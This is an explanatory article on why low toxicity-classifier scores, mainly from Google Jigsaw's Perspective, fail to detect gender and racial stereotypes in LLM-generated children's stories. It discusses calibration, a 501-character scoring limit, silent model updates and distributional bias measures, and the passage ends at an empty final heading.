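# Why a low toxicity score does not rule out harm in children's stories

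## Toxicity scores, stereotypes and the difference between them

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that write text on request. Parents can ask one for a personalised bedtime story. Researchers have begun to study these stories, and some have checked their safety with toxicity classifiers, which are models trained to rate text for rudeness and abuse. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A low rating suggests that a story contains no abuse. It is much weaker evidence that the story contains no stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs about what the members of a group are like or should do, because a writer can express a stereotype in friendly words.

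One parent might type "Write a bedtime story for my daughter", and another might type the same request with "son" instead of "daughter". Both replies below are fictional.

> Once upon a time there was a girl named Elsie, who had long golden hair and the softest voice in the valley. One evening she found a little fox shivering in the garden. Elsie wrapped it in her best blue shawl and sang until it stopped trembling. In the morning the fox's family came to fetch it, and they told Elsie how lovely and kind she was. She smiled and went in to help with breakfast.

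> Once upon a time there was a boy named Tom, the bravest boy in the valley. One evening he heard that a little fox had lost its way in the forest. Tom lit a torch, called his friends together and told each of them where to search. He crossed the river alone, found the fox on the far bank and led everyone home in the dark. The whole village cheered, and asked Tom where he would go next.

Nobody in either story insults, threatens or swears at anybody, so a toxicity classifier should pass both. Elsie is praised for being pretty and gentle, while Tom is brave, gives the orders and gets a cheer. If the names were swapped, so that Tom sang to the fox and Elsie led the search, the language would be just as polite, and a measure of rudeness would not detect the swap. A parent who read only one of the stories would probably notice nothing either, since plenty of good stories have a kind girl or a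 brave boy.

### How a score becomes a verdict

To build a toxicity classifier, developers have readers mark the comments they find toxic in a large collection, then train a model until its output tends to agree with those marks. The model can then score text that no one has labelled, but what it detects depends on what the readers were looking for. Perspective API's introductory page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive a person out of the conversation. "Toxicity" has that sense throughout this subject. The definition suits a newspaper's comment section, but it includes nothing about how a text portrays girls or boys.

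The classifier gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the model rates the text as more toxic. In the sample requests in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low score and another comment gets 0.9. Some users read the score as a share of people. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for LLMs, explains 0.7 as seven in ten human moderators considering the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, arguing that the score corresponds neither to how severe a text is nor to how much human labellers agree about it.

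Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as toxic. *aiXamine* uses 0.5 as the line between "Safe" and "Unsafe", and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of toxic output from language models, used the same threshold to separate toxic from non-toxic text. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, used 0.75. The Coral Project's tool for screening reader comments has a default of 0.8, according to its documentation, *talk plugin toxic comments*. A comment that scores 0.6 is therefore toxic by the first two standards but not by the other two.

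Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more harmless texts (false positives), while raising it lets more harmful ones pass (false negatives). Moving the threshold only helps, though, if harmful texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. If Elsie's and Tom's stories both score near zero, and the versions with the names swapped do too, no threshold will separate the stereotyped pair from the reversed one. Real generated stories do score low. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 0.06 for its collection of bedtime stories, far below all four thresholds.

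### Abuse, coded hostility and stereotypes

Overt toxicity is hostility that anyone can see in the wording, in the form of insults, slurs, threats or profanity. The story would contain some if one of Tom's friends had shouted "Shut up, you stupid idiot" across the river. Toxicity classifiers are designed to catch this kind of language.

Implicit hate speech demeans a group through indirect or coded language. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." The sentence contains no slur, so the reader has to infer the insult. To collect such messages, ElSherief and colleagues took Twitter posts by American hate groups and removed those that contained words from published lists of slurs and swear words. Human annotators then read a sample of the remaining posts and, by majority vote, judged 4,909 of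 them to be implicit hate.

A stereotype stated in a single sentence may contain no hostility. "Asians are good at math", an example from *StereoSet* (2020), a benchmark for stereotypes in language models, sounds like a compliment. *StereoSet* reports that a program that sorts text into positive and negative sentiment classified 41% of the benchmark's stereotypes as negative, compared with 33% of the sentences that contradicted a stereotype. A filter for negative language would therefore have missed more than half of the stereotypes, though not all of those were flattering, because the program had only two categories and counted neutral sentences as positive.

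A compliment can be a stereotype. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines a stereotype by the structure of the claim, whatever its tone. The speaker treats the members of a group as alike, sets them apart from other people, and makes a trait a sign of truly belonging to the group. The definition covers positive, neutral and negative claims, as well as statements about what a group should or shouldn't be. "Girls should be gentle" would count, and so would "girls are gentle", even if a grandmother in a story says it warmly.

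Stereotypes and implicit hate speech overlap. ElSherief and colleagues count a stereotype as implicit hate when it ties a protected group to something like crime or terrorism. Most stereotypes seem to fall outside this overlap. In *Social Bias Probing*, Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) took thousands of stereotypes from annotations of harmful social media posts, including posts from a white supremacist forum, and found that the majority showed no features of hate speech. Many contained no openly offensive term. Children's stories are a much gentler setting, so one would expect the stereotypes in them to be worded with even less hostility.

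All of these examples fit in one sentence, and a careful reader could underline them. Some stereotypes can't be underlined, because they exist only as a pattern across many stories. Rooein and colleagues found that the words "flower", "garden" and "love" went with stories requested for a daughter, while "wisdom" and "dragon" went with stories for a son. There is nothing wrong with a dragon. The correlations were also weak, 0.15 for "flower" and 0.08 for "dragon", so a great many stories broke the pattern. The stereotype consists in the tilt of the whole collection. Rooein and colleagues call bias of this sort implicit, meaning that the stories carry it without hostile wording. (Psychologists use "implicit bias" for something else, a person's unconscious attitudes.)

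A pattern of this kind can consist entirely of praise. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people of various races and genders. They identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions from those of white people and of men. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.83 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, and none of the distinguishing words in the main results was negative. Yet the distinguishing words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate".

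Cheng and colleagues then generated 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of race and gender and found similar themes. Martial arts distinguished the stories about Asian characters, and "determined" and "worked hard" distinguished those about women of colour. Apart from explicit descriptions of identity, the words that distinguished the stories about white characters were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". A single story about a determined woman is fine, but it becomes a problem when models repeatedly give one group hardship to overcome and let another be ordinary.

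### Agency, communion and matched prompts

Much of the work on gender describes characters using two dimensions from social psychology, agency and communion. Agency is about acting, leading and achieving, and communion is about caring, sharing and relating to others. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of generated stories. They told participants to look for initiative, independent decisions, persistence and influence over events as signs of agency, and for signs of communion that included kindness, nurturing, cooperation and concern for others. By these criteria, Tom's story is high in agency because of the plan, the orders and the solo river crossing, and Elsie's is high in communion.

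Neither dimension is bad, and a boy who never hears a story about comforting a frightened animal is missing something too. Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that when a request specifies only that the listener is a daughter or a son, and not what the child likes, changing the gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles on offer. Under this principle, a parent can still ask for a princess story because the child loves princesses.

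To trace a difference to its cause, researchers use matched prompts, which are identical except for one detail. In the design of Muthukumarana and colleagues, each prompt names a storyteller, a child and the family's country of origin. If researchers replace "daughter" with "son" and keep the model, storyteller and country the same, that word is the only thing in the request that could have changed the story.

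Chance could also have changed it, because an LLM usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same request. So they asked for five stories from every version of the prompt and compared the totals over thousands of matched settings. A single pair of stories like Elsie's and Tom's would prove nothing about a model, even if a model had written them.

Matched prompts show that the stories differ and which word caused the difference. To test whether the difference follows a stereotype, the researcher must state the stereotype beforehand, for example that boys lead and girls care. Whether the difference narrows what the stories offer to one group of children is a third question. Muthukumarana and colleagues keep these claims separate and say that their counts of agency and communion words bear on the first two. To show a narrowing, someone would have to establish how the words are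 used in the plots.

### Detecting bias and showing harm

The possible harm in stories like these is usually called representational harm, which is harm done by how a text portrays a group or leaves it out. It differs from allocational harm, in which people lose access to something such as a job, a loan or a home, because a bedtime story doesn't decide who gets these things. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image-tagging systems, describes the concern that systems that only produce descriptions can affect what people believe about social groups, and through those beliefs the groups' standing in society.

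Representational harm is defined in more than one way. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines it by the text alone, as a reference to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. By that definition, a stereotyped story is a harm even if no child ever hears it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* defines the harm by its effect on people, so under that definition a story that changes nobody's mind might do no harm.

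Corvi and colleagues try to resolve this with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters words, makes a request by uttering them, and may get someone to pass the salt. Similarly, an LLM outputs words, those words may amount to stereotyping, and the stereotyping may have effects. They reserve the word "harm" for the effects. But they count the further entrenchment of an unjust social hierarchy as an effect, and they hold that this happens as soon as the system produces the text. Changes in what people believe or feel may follow at once or later. So even on their account, a stereotyped story can be harmful before anyone has shown that it influenced a child. Finding out whether it influences children requires evidence about children specifically.

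Two questions remain, and evidence about one does little to answer the other. The first is whether a toxicity score can detect the bias in a story or a set of stories. Researchers can test this without involving children, by checking whether the classifier gives higher scores to texts that people have already judged to be biased than to comparable texts without the bias. The second is whether the bias harms children. Answering that requires studies that compare what children believe, feel or choose after hearing different stories. A classifier could completely miss a stereotype that has no measurable effect on anyone. But a pattern too weak to notice in any one story could also have a cumulative effect over years of bedtime stories.

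Researchers who study generated stories have mostly analyzed the text and treated its effect on children as a reasonable concern without testing it. *Bias in Language Models* (2024), which uses bedtime stories to test for links between gender and occupation, expresses the belief that such stories may subtly shape which jobs children think are open to them. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that the differences they found do not establish direct psychological harm. Rooein and colleagues are less consistent. They allow that the biases in generated stories "may or may not be negative", but then warn that stories with low toxicity scores may still contain "implicit harmful biases". Their word counts support the warning about implicit bias but cannot show that it harms children.

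## What the Perspective model measures

Jigsaw built Perspective for people who run online discussions. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews and Jigsaw's public documents to trace the project to a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The women described relentless attempts to silence them, and the team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. That is why the second half of Perspective's definition of toxicity is about whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. The choice of training texts, the instructions to raters and the meaning of the score reflect the same purpose.

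### Comments, raters and labels

The first training texts included comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw hired workers through the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower to rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers first took a test on examples with known answers. At least ten of them rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label. They also answered five yes-or-no questions about whether the comment was profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening, and whether it attacked someone's identity.

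Jigsaw later published some of its data. Its *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger private collection of 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, drawn from text that websites and other clients had sent to Perspective for scoring. People wrote almost all of this text to each other online, so a bedtime story is unusual input for the model.

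Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive someone away. The instructions to the workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, instead covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments and any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that a worker could therefore mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

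To meet the public definition, a comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. "You're an idiot, see you at the pub," written to an old friend, is rude but won't make the friend leave. A newcomer who is told "Most women find this thread a bit technical, so don't feel bad" might well leave, even though the comment is polite. Neither comment meets the definition, but a worker could have marked both as toxic.

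The second comment is also a stereotype, so in principle the looser rule let raters label some polite prejudice as toxic. To do so, a rater had to imagine the newcomer leaving after reading the comment, and some raters would see only a friendly remark. The raters' own identities probably affected these judgements, since Jigsaw found in its own research that identity made a statistically significant difference to how raters labelled comments about identity. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document the demographics of the people who labelled Perspective's training data.

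It isn't clear that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. An insult that repels its target can still entertain other readers.

Neither version of the rule fits a bedtime story. A rater given the story about Elsie, who sings to the fox and helps with breakfast, could easily have checked the first condition, because nothing in the story is rude. The second condition would have made no sense, because a story has no discussion to leave. A child who likes Elsie will probably ask for the story again and hear the stereotype again.

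### The model and its six attributes

An early version of the model predicted these labels from a "bag of words", which records the words in a comment but not their order. Later versions converted each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and fed the lists into a neural network. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words or combinations of words raise the score.

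The model that Lees and colleagues describe processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using a fixed list of words. During training, it learns which short runs of bytes belong together. This makes it better at handling deliberate misspellings such as "st*pid", emoji, and comments that mix two languages. Jigsaw first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using billions of messages and a large collection of web pages, and then trained it on the labelled comments. In December 2021, Jigsaw began using it for ten languages. It kept an older model for English at first but planned to replace it.

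For each text, Perspective returns separate scores for a set of attributes. Toxicity is the main one and the one that most researchers use. Severe toxicity comes from the same ratings but concentrates on the "very toxic" end. The other four in regular service when Rieder and Skop wrote were insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. (A score for sexually explicit text was still experimental.)

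None of the six measures whether a text stereotypes anyone. If the story about Tom crossing the river to rescue the fox had a ferryman who called Tom a brainless toad, that would be an insult. If the ferryman said he'd throw Tom in the river, that would be a threat, and if he swore, that would be profanity. Severe toxicity would require him to say something like this with real hatred.

Identity attack is the attribute closest to stereotyping, because it concerns groups. It would cover a ferryman who shouts that girls are stupid and that he won't have one on his boat. But a narrator might remark fondly that Elsie, like all good girls, stayed at home to help with breakfast. This remark is a stereotype in the sense used here, because it conveys what a girl should be like, but it doesn't attack anyone.

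Jigsaw also trained models on other questions for one client, The New York Times. The newspaper shared 16 million comments that its moderators had reviewed, together with their reasons for rejecting some of them. Jigsaw used these to build another eight models, which score things like incoherence, spam, attacks on an article's author and the likelihood that a Times moderator would reject the comment. The moderators produced the labels in their daily work, which gave them no reason to record how a comment portrayed girls.

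### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw describes the score as a probability. Rieder and Skop quote its documentation, which says the score shows "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having a given attribute. A Jigsaw engineer made the same point in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, adding that scores in the middle of the range indicate low confidence. According to an early web page from Conversation AI, the Jigsaw group behind Perspective, the toxicity model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

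Critics dispute that the score is a usable probability. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) write in *Biases in Toxicity Detection Models* that it "lacks absolute meaning". A score is calibrated if it matches how often something happens, so that about 70 out of every 100 comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective's scores uncalibrated and attribute this to how Jigsaw normalised them. According to its technical documentation, Jigsaw used a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real comment sections.

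If 1,000 comments in the half-toxic dataset score 0.7, and the score is perfectly calibrated there, 700 of them are toxic and 300 are harmless. On a website where only one comment in 20 is toxic, toxic comments are a tenth as common as in the dataset (5% instead of 50%), and harmless ones are 1.9 times as common (95% instead of 50%). If the comments are otherwise similar, the 700 toxic comments become 70 and the 300 harmless ones become 570. Only 70 of the 640 comments that score 0.7 are then toxic, which is 11% instead of 70%.

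So Jigsaw's account could be accurate for its artificial dataset but misleading when applied elsewhere. The two sides do agree that the score does not measure severity. A mild insult that every reader would notice can score higher than a vicious one in coded language.

The same correction makes low scores even lower. A comment that scores 0.06, the average that Rooein and colleagues reported for their bedtime stories, would have a 6% chance of being toxic in the half-toxic dataset, but only about a 0.3% chance on the website. If stories behave like comments, poor calibration does not weaken a low score as evidence that a story contains no abuse. But recalibrating the score does not make it evidence about stereotypes.

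Scores also depend on the language of the text. Nogara and colleagues took German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Machine translation may have softened some insults, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the German versions of 12,000 Wikipedia summaries, which contain little abuse in any language, also scored higher than the English ones. A researcher who compared German and English bedtime stories by their toxicity scores might therefore find a difference unrelated to the stories' content.

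### Text without its surroundings

Perspective scores each text by itself. "Nice work, genius" gets the same score whether it compliments a friend who has passed an exam or mocks a colleague who has deleted the files. Jigsaw also showed the crowd workers comments without the conversation around them.

Jigsaw studied the problem of rating comments without context. Its research page summarises an experiment in which some raters could see the previous comment. The extra context made some comments seem more toxic and others less so, and it reversed a significant share of the labels. However, giving classifiers the same context did not improve them. The lack of context was therefore partly a limit of the technology of the time.

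Unlike a comment, a story contains much of its own context. If a giant sneers that girls can't climb and Elsie then climbs the beanstalk, the ending shows that the giant was wrong. Online comments rarely work like this, so the training data probably contained few examples from which a model could learn to recognise the pattern. A story written to counter a stereotype may well score higher than one that subtly reinforces it, because the first includes an open insult.

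### The first 501 characters

Perspective may not have scored the end of any text longer than a short paragraph. Hartmann and colleagues state that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each text and that Jigsaw's documentation omitted this limit. They did not test the limit themselves. Talas and Hutchings (2023) found it by accident while studying song lyrics on a forum for cybercriminals, and reported it in *Hacker's Paradise*.

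Talas and Hutchings scored 1,888 posts containing lyrics and then read a sample of those with lower scores. One post was full of swearing but scored only 0.18. It had a few mild lines of opinion before the lyrics, and when the researchers deleted those lines, the score rose to 0.63.

They then put different lengths of a harmless passage, an English translation of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", in front of each post in the sample. The more padding they added, the lower the scores fell. Once the padding passed 500 characters, every post got exactly the same score. Padding with 501 blank spaces also gave every post the same score, 0.14.

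This is good evidence that the limit existed when they ran the tests, because it's hard to think of another reason why foul and harmless lyrics would get identical scores. Jigsaw's documentation gave the maximum request size as 20 kilobytes, about 20,000 characters of plain English, and all of their requests were under 4 kilobytes. Perspective returned no warning, and its response gave the length of the whole text, as if it had scored all of it. They reported the behaviour to the Perspective team as a suspected bug, but their paper records no reply.

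One possible explanation is that Lees and colleagues trained their model on sequences of at most 512 bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so the two limits nearly match. The match is only suggestive, because English still used the older model when they wrote. It is also unclear whether Jigsaw later removed the limit.

Tom's story has 78 words and just under 400 characters, so Perspective would have scored all of it. A 200-word story would have about 1,000 characters if its words were equally short, and more if they were longer. Perspective would have scored at most half of such a story, and usually rather less.

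The missing half would have contained the ending, which tends to include the characters' rewards and an explanation of the moral. It could also have contained abuse. If the ferryman only loses his temper on the second page, a low score would be wrong even by Perspective's own definition of toxicity. Researchers who know about the limit can avoid this by splitting a story into short pieces and scoring each one.

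### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw updated Perspective's models from time to time, with good reason, since people keep inventing new slurs. Rieder and Skop report that the updates came as numbered releases. But researchers could not choose which release scored their texts, and Hartmann and colleagues found no public log of the changes. Jigsaw announced updates only to an online group, and admitted that it could not announce every one.

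*RealToxicityPrompts*, an early study of toxic output from language models, included 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, with their Perspective scores. When other researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) describes a second test, which used saved text from an earlier study. That study had measured how toxic several models became when they continued a toxic prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and its result was the highest score among the 25, averaged over all the prompts. GPT-3 originally received 0.75. When Pozzobon and her co-authors rescored the same continuations, it received 0.62.

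If someone compared a new model's score with GPT-3's published 0.75, part of the apparent improvement would therefore have come from the update. Rankings changed too. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had scored its 37 models at different times. When the researchers rescored them all on the same date, one OpenAI model moved from 34th place to 23rd, where a lower number means less toxic output.

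If one team scored its stories in 2021 and another did so in 2025, their average scores could differ because the stories differ or because Jigsaw changed the model in between. This is mostly not a problem within a single study, as long as the researchers score all the stories at about the same time.

### How well it did its own job, and other jobs

Perspective did very well on the task Jigsaw trained it for. Lees and colleagues tested the version then in use on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, and it achieved an AUC of 0.974. This means that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test labels also came from Jigsaw's annotators, so the result shows that Perspective reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but not whether that idea suits other purposes.

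Many researchers had other purposes. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Setting aside 18 critiques, they sorted the remaining 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate the output of language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter the training data of language models | 29 |

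They are most troubled by researchers who set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model, report a toxicity score, and never mention that toxicity is something different. Researchers who certified children's stories as safe based on a toxicity score alone would be making the same mistake.

Political incivility is one example of what can go wrong. Gervais and colleagues had people read tweets by members of the US Congress and mark the uncivil ones, then checked how well Perspective's scores identified them. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

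F1 combines two measures of a classifier, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of texts that should be flagged that the classifier did flag. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is low if either measure is low, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

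To see what 0.33 looks like, imagine 1,000 tweets of which 100 are uncivil. A classifier flags 260 tweets and is right about 60 of them. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 23%, and its F1 is 0.33. It has missed 40 uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 200 civil ones. (These numbers are invented, and other combinations give the same F1.)

The F1 of 0.33 and the AUC of 0.974 can't be compared directly because they are different measures, but the contrast fits the argument of Hartmann and colleagues. A politician can be uncivil in clean language, for example by accusing an opponent of hating the country, and Jigsaw never asked its raters about that or about stereotypes. The incivility result doesn't show how Perspective would perform on stereotyped stories, but it is a reason not to assume that a good toxicity classifier is also good at detecting related problems.

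There is also a reasonable defence of Perspective, and much of it comes from its critics. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and several of its datasets, which few commercial rivals did. When early tests showed that harmless sentences scored as toxic because they named an identity, Jigsaw published the failure and held a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw let people look for them, and they caution against concluding that it was worse than closed tools. They also cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models on real-world data, though it still performed very poorly in absolute terms.

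Jigsaw discouraged websites from using Perspective to moderate without human review, on the grounds that such models will always make mistakes. A moderator who uses the score to decide which comments to read first can correct these mistakes, but they go uncorrected when a researcher averages the scores of thousands of stories that nobody reads.

### Closure, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

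Jigsaw will end Perspective's service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not help users move to another tool. The company says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a separate product of this kind. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a story or check a published score. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts.

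Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can download it and keep a copy, which protects them from unannounced updates and closures. It still follows Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. These used the Wikipedia comments, the Civil Comments collection and a multilingual task built on both. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Replacing Perspective with Detoxify would make a story study easier to repeat, but it would not make the score more informative about stereotypes.

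OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that checks text for developers, departs further from Jigsaw's definition. It sorts content into thirteen fixed categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and these do not depend on whether the text would make anyone leave a discussion. That suits stories somewhat better, since a violent scene is a problem in a bedtime story even if every character is polite. But the endpoint has no category for stereotypes, and Elsie's breakfast would not fall under any of the thirteen.

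The endpoint also makes developers dependent on a single company again. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers reach it through a name ending in "latest", and that OpenAI can change the model under that name. They consider guard models more flexible, since these judge a text against a written policy the user supplies, although the result then depends on who writes the policy.

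## Why scoring one story at a time cannot reveal a pattern across stories

Perspective and its alternatives all score one text at a time. If a filter keeps every story that scores below a threshold, a whole collection passes whenever each story in it passes. The result doesn't depend on which child receives which story, so the collection passes no matter how unevenly the stories are distributed among children.

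Suppose a company generates 1,000 bedtime stories for daughters and 1,000 for sons. The hero leads an expedition in 600 of the sons' stories and 400 of the daughters', and comforts a friend in the rest. Every story gets a toxicity score of 0.03 and passes, even though the hero leads an expedition 1.5 times as often in the stories for sons.

If the model gave sons and daughters the leading role equally often, a gap of 200 stories would occur by chance less than once in a trillion attempts. With only ten stories for each group, a split of six to four would mean very little, because a model that let the hero lead in half of all stories, whether for sons or daughters, would still produce a gap of at least two stories about half the time.

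### The log ratio

The log ratio is a convenient measure of the imbalance. It is the natural logarithm of the sons' figure divided by the daughters', which here is ln(600/400) = 0.41. A value of zero would mean that the leading role was equally common in both groups. A positive value means it is more common for sons, and a negative value means it is more common for daughters. If the groups differ in size, the calculation needs each group's share of leading heroes instead of the count.

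Log ratios are useful because, unlike ordinary ratios, they are symmetric. Sons get the leading role 1.5 times as often as daughters, so daughters get it 0.67 times as often as sons. Those two ratios describe the same imbalance but don't look equally far from 1. Their log ratios, 0.41 and −0.41, are equally far from 0. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a log ratio converts it back to an ordinary ratio, so 0.41 becomes about 1.5, or 50% more.

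Muthukumarana and colleagues apply the same measure to real stories, but they count words associated with a trait per 1,000 words of story instead of counting heroes. The gaps they found were much smaller than 0.41.

A log ratio doesn't show how common something is. If the hero led an expedition in six of the sons' stories and four of the daughters', the log ratio would again be 0.41, even though 99.5% of the stories would be about something else. It makes sense to report the counts as well.

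Other measures give different numbers for the same stories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in about 650,000 generated stories using a measure called lift, which divides a trait's frequency in one group by its frequency overall. In the invented collection, 60% of the sons' stories and 50% of all stories have a leading hero, so the lift is 1.2. Le Jeune and colleagues kept only associations with a lift of at least 2, so their cut-off would discard this pattern. With two groups of equal size, the lift can reach 2 only if every instance of the trait falls in one group. The cut-off is less strict in their own study, which often compares more than two groups. Like a toxicity filter, a measure of distribution still needs a threshold that someone has to justify.

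### Exchanging the two sets of stories

Now suppose the company makes a mistake and sends the sons' stories to the daughters and the daughters' stories to the sons. The texts haven't changed, so neither have their scores. But the log ratio has gone from 0.41 to −0.41. The company could share out its 1,000 leading heroes in many other ways:

| Leading heroes for sons | Leading heroes for daughters | Log ratio | Average score in each group |
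|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 2.20 | 0.03 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 600 | −0.41 | 0.03 |

Someone with only the scores could not tell these four collections apart, because the scores don't show who received each story. A more accurate toxicity classifier would not help, since 0.03 may be the right score for every story. To calculate the log ratio, a researcher has to know who each story was for and what its hero does. The company could remove the imbalance without rewriting any stories, by swapping 100 of the sons' stories about expeditions with 100 of the daughters' stories about comforting a friend.

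Like the classifier, a parent who reads one story cannot see a pattern across stories. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied how OpenAI's models respond to users with different names. They warn that small biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate "even if they are undetected by any single user". One of their examples is a request for project ideas in "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Either reading is reasonable, and ChatGPT gave both, but in proportions that varied with the user's name. When the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5", the difference disappeared. An imbalance measured with one wording of a request may therefore not appear with another.

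Comparing stories in pairs helps, provided there are many pairs. If a family with a son and a daughter asks the invented company for one story each, the chance that the son's hero leads and the daughter's comforts is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and in the remaining 48% of families both heroes do the same thing. So most families would not see the stereotyped pair. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which here leaves 20%. Without the subtraction, they would count some randomness as bias.

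*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, defines distributional biases as those "not apparent in a single sample", which emerge only over many samples. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* similarly distinguishes instance harm, which a single output can do, from distributional harm, which outputs do in aggregate. Of the 17 language model tests it classifies, only four address instance harm, including the toxicity test *RealToxicityPrompts*, while the tests for stereotypes mostly address distributional harm. Because a toxicity score measures instance harm, a low one does little to rule out bias in how stories treat girls and boys, which is largely a distributional harm.

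### What an average can hide

Researchers often report a single average for thousands of stories, which loses information that the individual scores contained. Suppose 990 stories score 0.02 and ten score 0.95. The average is still about 0.03, the same as in the invented collection, even though ten of the stories contain something vile.

An average limits how many stories can have high toxicity scores, because scores can't fall below zero. If the average is 0.06, as it was for the bedtime stories of Rooein and colleagues, at most 12% of the stories can score 0.5 or higher, since 12% of 0.5 is 0.06. Real bedtime stories are unlikely to come near that limit, but 12% is a lot of stories, and the average alone can't rule it out.

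Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, show that averaging can also shrink a difference between groups. They had GPT-2, an early language model, complete a set of sentence openings 20 times each. When they took only the most toxic completion for each opening, the toxicity score for completions about Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times the score for those about European Americans. When they took the ten most toxic, the ratio fell to 1.05 because the milder completions diluted the difference.

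A few abusive stories hidden among many harmless ones are easy to find by looking at the highest scores or counting how many exceed a threshold. Neither check reveals the uneven pattern across the expedition stories, because all 2,000 of them score 0.03.

### What a better classifier could catch

Some stereotypes appear within a single text, such as a grandmother's remark that girls should be gentle. A classifier trained to recognise stereotypes could flag that remark without seeing any other story. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* notes that some stereotypes are so harmful that a model should never produce them, even if it produces the opposite claim just as often. Checking one text at a time is the right method for those stereotypes, because the goal is to avoid them entirely rather than to balance them.

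The expedition stories contain no such sentence. If a company still set a filter to remove every story that fits the stereotype, it would delete 600 stories for sons in which the hero leads and 600 stories for daughters in which the hero comforts. Every remaining story for a son would have a hero who comforts a friend, and every remaining story for a daughter would have one who leads an expedition. The filter would replace a moderate imbalance with a total one in the other direction and discard 1,200 good stories.

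### Comparing average scores between groups

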